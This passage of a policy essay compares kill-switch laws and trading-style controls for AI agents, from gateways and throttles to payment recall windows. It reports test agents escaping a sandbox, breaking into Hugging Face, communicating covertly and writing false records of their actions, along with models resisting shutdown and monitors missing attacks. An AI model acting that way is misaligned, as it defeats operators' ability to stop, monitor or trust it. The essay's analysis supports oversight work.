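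The bill is also too narrow. It came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the evaluation used an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could argue that an agent is no longer in a test once it has escaped into another company's systems. But the bill also requires the company to have earned $500 million from the system, which would be hard to meet for a model it had never sold. The sponsors could fix this by covering any sufficiently large model a company runs and limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

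On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also supported requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### The British proposal to shut down data centres

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a last-resort power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from several parties. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on it. Under the text in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a minister could have directed the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would have needed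 reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in relevant computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

The amendment would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply, keep secure communication channels with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. RTS 6 has no comparable general conditions for restarting an algorithm. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled requirements or ordered compensation.

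Like the American bill, it would probably not have covered an unreleased model that escaped from a test, because it applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September 2026, and the government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). The second point is a good objection to relying on such a power against an attack from abroad, but a weaker one to having the power for a system that runs in a British data centre and threatens a British hospital.

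On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which deals with learning from AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes the opposite objection, that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Neither Miller nor Smith mentions a power to order a shutdown.

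The bill was still not law at the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming. By then the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His government has not proposed to enforce anything that broad at home.

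### Being able to stop and being ordered to stop

These laws and proposals include both a duty on whoever runs a system to be able to stop it and a power for a government to order a stop. The duty appears in Article 12 of RTS 6, Article 14 of the AI Act and the first part of the American bill. The power appears in Article 93, the second part of the American bill and the British amendments.

The argument for placing the duty on the operator is that it is closest to the system. It sees the alerts first, knows what depends on the system and can act without persuading an official. The duty is also useful every day, since most faults are too small for a minister to handle. Its main weakness is that an operator may be able to stop the system but not do so. Stopping may reduce revenue or embarrass the company, while much of the harm falls on others. Knight's staff had strong financial reasons to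 stop and still took about 45 minutes, so an operator whose mistakes mainly cost other people money could well take longer.

The ThoughtSpot executive objects that a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents on shared infrastructure, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive would prefer to know which credentials and network connections each agent can use and be able to revoke them separately. This is a good argument against a single switch, but it supports a duty to be able to stop selectively, like the one in Article 12.

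A government power can help when the operator is unwilling to act, cannot be reached or disagrees that anything is wrong. Lieu argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and this is probably the best reason to legislate in advance. Without a clear law, officials might hesitate in an emergency, or act without the limits and appeals that a statute can provide.

Officials will nearly always be slower, however. Suppose a company needs 20 minutes to recognise a fault and inform a ministry, and the ministry takes three hours to consult other departments and issue an order. A system taking ten actions a second would take 120,000 actions in that time. The power is more useful against a threat that lasts for days, such as a company that keeps operating a dangerous model. Officials may also order an unnecessary stop, just as a venue may wrongly suspend a market maker, and much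 of the harm would fall on hospitals or power companies that rely on the model. A government could even threaten a shutdown to pressure a company for political reasons. The right to appeal in the American bill offers some protection, but a company would remain shut down until its appeal was decided.

A power to order a stop also achieves little if nobody has built the means to carry it out. The American bill and Sobel's amendment therefore both require the equipment or technical capability in advance. That duty can work without the power in most cases, so legislators who can agree on only one should start with the duty.

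## Whether the trading controls can work for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions through software tools without a person approving each one. A company might use one to answer customers, update a website or pay suppliers. Such an agent can act faster than staff can check its work, which is the problem the trading rules address. But a trading stop works partly because of the way markets are organised. It depends on six conditions:

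- All of a firm's orders pass through known gateways.
- Orders are few in kind, and firms can measure them in numbers such as price and quantity.
- A firm can withdraw an order that has not yet executed.
- A firm can trace each order to the algorithm that sent it.
- A separate organisation, the venue, can also stop the firm's trading.
- The algorithm does not act against the stop.

An agent with a web browser, an e-mail account and its owner's passwords meets hardly any of these conditions. But a company that runs an agent with a narrow task can create most of them.

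### Gateways, and actions that can be counted

A trading firm can block its orders at a small number of connections, whatever the algorithm is doing. An agent that can browse the web and run code has many more ways to act, and staff would have to know all of them to block it from outside. Switching off the computer may not be enough either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so they can't be shut down at a single point.

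The operator can instead build a gateway, a single program that holds the passwords and handles every use the agent makes of a short list of tools. Staff can then stop the agent by closing the gateway. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works similarly by blocking the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. That range resembles the selective cancellation that Article 12 of RTS 6 requires. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that is possible only if the agent has no other credentials.

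Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose gateways on a larger scale in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that many agents working together could do things that none could do alone, so they would place the agents in a controlled market where every input and output passes through a monitored channel. They acknowledge a "leakage problem": agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and any channel that lets them do so could also let harm through. An agent that only pays invoices loses little if its operator closes the other channels, but a research assistant that has to read unfamiliar websites would lose much of its purpose.

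Numerical limits are harder to transfer to AI agents than gateways are. An order to buy 500 shares at no more than €10 each can cost the firm at most €5,000, so the firm can limit the damage without knowing why the algorithm sent the order. An e-mail has no comparable figure that caps the harm it can do. An agent limited to 20 e-mails an hour could still send the records of 50,000 customers in a single message.

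Operators therefore need to limit quantities more directly tied to the harm, such as the number of recipients, the number of records an agent can read or delete, or the amount of money it can spend. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, gives the example of hospital ordering systems that block doses outside a set range. Where no useful numerical limit exists, the agent can prepare the action and leave a person to carry it out. For example, a company could let an agent draft contracts but not send them.

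### Withdrawing actions and tracing them

Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a program, but an e-mail cannot be undone once it is sent. An operator can make more actions reversible by delaying them, though this works only for actions that can wait. If the gateway holds each e-mail for ten minutes, staff can withdraw it before it goes out, much as a firm can cancel an unexecuted order.

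Agents may also have unfinished work with other agents. Suppose a purchasing agent asks ten others to find suppliers, and each can pay a deposit. If staff stop only the purchasing agent, the others can go on paying deposits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a stop to reach every process that an agent has started or delegated, which requires the operator to track them all. Their proposal includes procedures for resuming work safely if the stop proves unnecessary.

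An operator can trace an action only if it can tell agents apart from each other and from people. If an agent works through an employee's account, the records may show only the employee's name. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. A gateway could then stop one agent without stopping the others, and outsiders would know whom to contact.

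Several outsiders might be able to fill the trading venue's role for an AI agent. A bank can refuse the agent's payments, but it cannot stop the agent from sending emails. The company that supplies the agent's AI model can cut off access, which stops nearly everything the agent does, but the company may not see what the customer's software does with the model's output. If an AI company runs its own model on its own computers, there may be no outsider who can stop it.

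### The Hugging Face incident

This was the situation in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked independently exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

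OpenAI had in effect built a gateway, but the agents got past it. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* adds that OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. An operator could hardly have listed all these routes in advance. A gateway should also keep its own log rather than rely on the agents' records, because about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false records of the agents' actions.

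METR mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July. Even the six days between the end of that period and the discovery are more than 100,000 times the five seconds RTS 6 allows for a trading alert. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a trading firm could also miss a fault for days if none of its alerts covered it. But a runaway trading algorithm soon produces abnormal numbers, while an agent exchanging messages may appear to be working normally.

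A test by Anthropic, another AI company, suggests that better monitoring alone will not solve this. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection all ten times, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. An operator that may never detect a fault needs limits that take effect without detection.

It is also unclear how much of the delay at OpenAI was due to slow detection. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the company, says it knew about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. METR did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. If Hawley is right, a faster alert would have achieved little unless someone also had a duty to act on it.

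The last of the six conditions is the most difficult. In tests, some AI models have resisted being stopped. Knight's router kept trading for 45 minutes, but it would not have looked for another route to the market if someone had disconnected it. Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

The best reply is that a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. A gateway that the agent cannot alter works the same way whether the agent is faulty or evasive. But the operator has to test it against deliberate attempts to get round it, as well as under heavy load. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. RTS 6 requires no comparable test of the kill functionality, because ordinary trading algorithms do not look for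 ways round it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI described its new safeguards in a letter to members of Congress on 2 September 2026. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous or unintended. After a particularly severe alert, the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

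This rule's strength is that staff who still did not understand the problem after half an hour would have to pause the system. RTS 6, by contrast, sets no deadline for acting on an alert.

But an automated system can do a lot in half an hour. An agent that takes one action a second can take 1,800 actions in that time, and 700 such agents can take 1.26 million. It would be safer to pause the activity at once and then spend the 30 minutes finding out whether the alarm was real. A false alarm would interrupt work for up to half an hour, which matters little in an internal test. The same interruption could be serious if a hospital depended on the system, so an operator might reasonably choose different rules for different uses.

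OpenAI ultimately wants its systems to shut down severely misbehaving agents automatically, which would remove the decision time. In September it was still developing this, according to *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* in The Indian Express. The company also said it had made it harder for its models to access the internet during safety tests and would monitor their use of tools more closely.

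OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, a 30-minute check would have been quick enough. The claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and the next incident may look different.

### Human approval and market-wide halts

If a person approved each of an agent's actions in advance, a fast stop would not be needed. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to approve all agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability (Breeden, 2026).

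A simple calculation supports her. If a company runs 400 agents and each takes one action every four minutes, they take 100 actions a minute. If each action takes 30 seconds to review, the company would need 50 reviewers working without a break. They would probably not check carefully, either. Wang and Saxena warn that someone who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is poorly placed to notice the one that is wrong. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Tomašev and colleagues still want people to verify important actions, but they accept that the volume could make this impossible and that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers.

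Breeden was also concerned that agents could respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents cause such herding. She said this work could examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. At the time, she said, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. British MPs had already accused the Bank and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

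Like any circuit breaker, a market-wide halt would also stop firms whose systems were working properly. Tomašev and colleagues propose a graduated version for their controlled market of agents. It would first raise transaction costs or slow particular agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if necessary. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over an unusual share of the computing power. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, which is a clearer condition for restarting than any in RTS 6. The researchers do not say where to set the thresholds, and they call for prototypes to test their ideas.

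A longer halt would also need a substitute for the agents. The economist Markus Brunnermeier suggests keeping a fallback market that works as markets did at least a decade ago, according to Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*. People could use it to trade in an AI emergency, but only if firms kept enough staff who knew how and practised regularly.

### AI agents that already trade

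AI agents come closest to meeting the six conditions in trading, so it is a good place to see whether developers make use of those conditions. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on large language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had published code, none of which enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that limits losses) outside the model.

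These are research designs, and the published code contains nothing that sends orders to a market. A European investment firm that used one would have to add the controls in RTS 6. But users of the code-sharing site GitHub have saved the most popular design, TradingAgents, as a favourite more than 100,000 times, and people who copy it may not know that it lacks these controls. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents took a median of more than 240 seconds to make one decision. If the only way to stop such an agent were to ask the model to reconsider, stopping it could take four minutes.

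The researchers then estimated the harm the missing controls might cause. They gave three language models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline saying it was under investigation for its accounts. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, usually all 300 shares. The researchers then added hundreds of agents that behaved like these models to a simulated market for one company's shares. They defined a flash crash as a fall in the price to at least 5% below the shares' true value.

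With 400 agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in every run. In a separate test without false news, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, and 400 agents based on the model DeepSeek deepened the fall to 17.3%. Wang and Saxena tested two controls outside the model. One, the "fast path", freezes new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp fall within a minute. The other, a set of hard limits, caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading after a 3% loss. The table gives the average deepest fall they measured with 400 DeepSeek agents.

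| Controls | After the false headline | After the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 9.2% |

A simulated version of the American Limit Up-Limit Down halt never triggered after the headline in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price that sets the band fell along with the price. Faster agents made things worse, and when they decided every 60 seconds, the large sale ended with the price down 35.9%. The stop therefore has to be faster than the model.

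A stop that sells an agent's holdings can also make a price fall worse. When the hard limits in the same study were replaced with a rule that automatically sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a price fall of more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next. This supports the separation in RTS 6 between cancelling orders and dealing with positions.

The simulation favours the controls in one respect, because most of the buying came from simulated value investors who always knew the true price and never withdrew. Freezing the agents therefore mainly removed sellers. If AI agents were the market makers, freezing them all could remove the buyers, as happened in 2010. The crash also depended partly on when the agents made decisions. When their decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600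 still did so in 97%. The controls also had a drawback in calm markets, where the fast path halted the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of controls more directly, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to buy a set quantity at low cost or act as market makers, under varying limits on their orders. The only misconduct that the detectors found was self-matching, in which an agent trades with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without limits or a reminder about conduct, and in 2 of 30 with the reminder.

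Limits that checked each order before it reached the market eliminated self-matching by rejecting any order that would have caused it. But the full set of limits also reduced the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on the number of prices at which it could quote, and only 16 would have traded with its own orders. Most of the reduction therefore came from a limit that did nothing to prevent self-matching, the only problem the agent had. A firm that recorded only the number of alerts would see a perfect result and miss the reduction in trading.

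The study also tested whether traders could avoid the limits by splitting orders. To prevent this, the researchers added a cap on the total. Search programs then found patterns of split orders that escaped the detection rules. A detector trained on trading data caught all 2,400 tested cases, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. The tests used a simple simulated market, so the percentages may not apply to real trading.

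When the simulator's limit on cancellations was triggered, the simulator rejected new orders but always let the agent cancel existing ones. Article 15 of RTS 6 does not include this exception.

*Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng, Granger and colleagues, 2026) finds that an AI trading agent becomes competitive with a fully pre-programmed algorithm when the agent makes only a narrow judgement and ordinary code does the calculations and closes the positions. A firm that designs its agent this way for profit also gets a system that is easier to stop.

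### An agent that pays suppliers

Payments resemble trading closely enough for most of the controls to transfer. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers but limits it to €20,000 per payment and 30 payments a minute. A fault makes the agent send wrong payments, and the company needs five minutes to stop it. The agent can send at most 150 payments, worth €3 million, by the formula for harm before a stop. If staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking an alert, the agent could send 900 payments worth €18 million in that time alone.

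The company can reduce this with a throttle. If the company normally makes no more than 25 payments an hour, it could disable the agent after 40 payments in an hour until a named employee turns it back on. At full speed the agent would reach the limit after 80 seconds, having sent at most €800,000. But a slower fault that produced 30 wrong payments an hour would never trigger the throttle, and could send €4.8 million in an eight-hour day. The company therefore also needs a daily limit on the total amount sent.

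It can also treat each invoice like a parent order and check the total paid against the approved amount. If the agent tried to pay a €12,000 invoice twice, this check would block the second payment. The check would not detect a false invoice, so someone other than the agent should approve invoices.

A recall window gives the company time to withdraw mistaken payments. Suppose the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes. The table shows the most money that could permanently leave the account if staff stop the agent after five or 40 minutes and withdraw all the payments still on hold. The figures are for an agent working at full speed with no daily limit.

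| Controls | Staff act after 5 minutes | Staff act after 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap and rate limit only | €3 million | €24 million |
| With the throttle | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| With the recall window | Nothing | €6 million |
| With both | Nothing | €800,000 |

The recall window works best if staff respond quickly, while the throttle limits the loss even if they do not. When the throttle triggers, it should also alert staff so that they can use the recall window before it closes. Suppliers wait half an hour longer for their money, but this will rarely matter.

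Finally, the bank can refuse payments, as a venue can reject orders. It could keep its own list of approved supplier accounts and a daily limit, neither of which the agent can change. If the agent tried to pay an unknown account, the bank would refuse even if all the company's controls had failed. Wang and Saxena point out that payment systems already apply transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring to every payer, human or not. This gives payments an advantage over fields where an operator would have to build such controls from nothing. However, a bank cannot tell whether a payment to an approved supplier is for the right amount, and it has no control over accounts at other banks.

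All these limits work only if the agent has no other way to spend money. If it can send e-mails, it might ask an employee to make a payment by hand, and that payment would not count towards the agent's limits. The company should either withhold the e-mail tool or tell its staff never to pay on the agent's instructions. It also needs someone who can pay urgent bills while the agent is off, because stopping the agent could otherwise leave the company without electricity or supplies.
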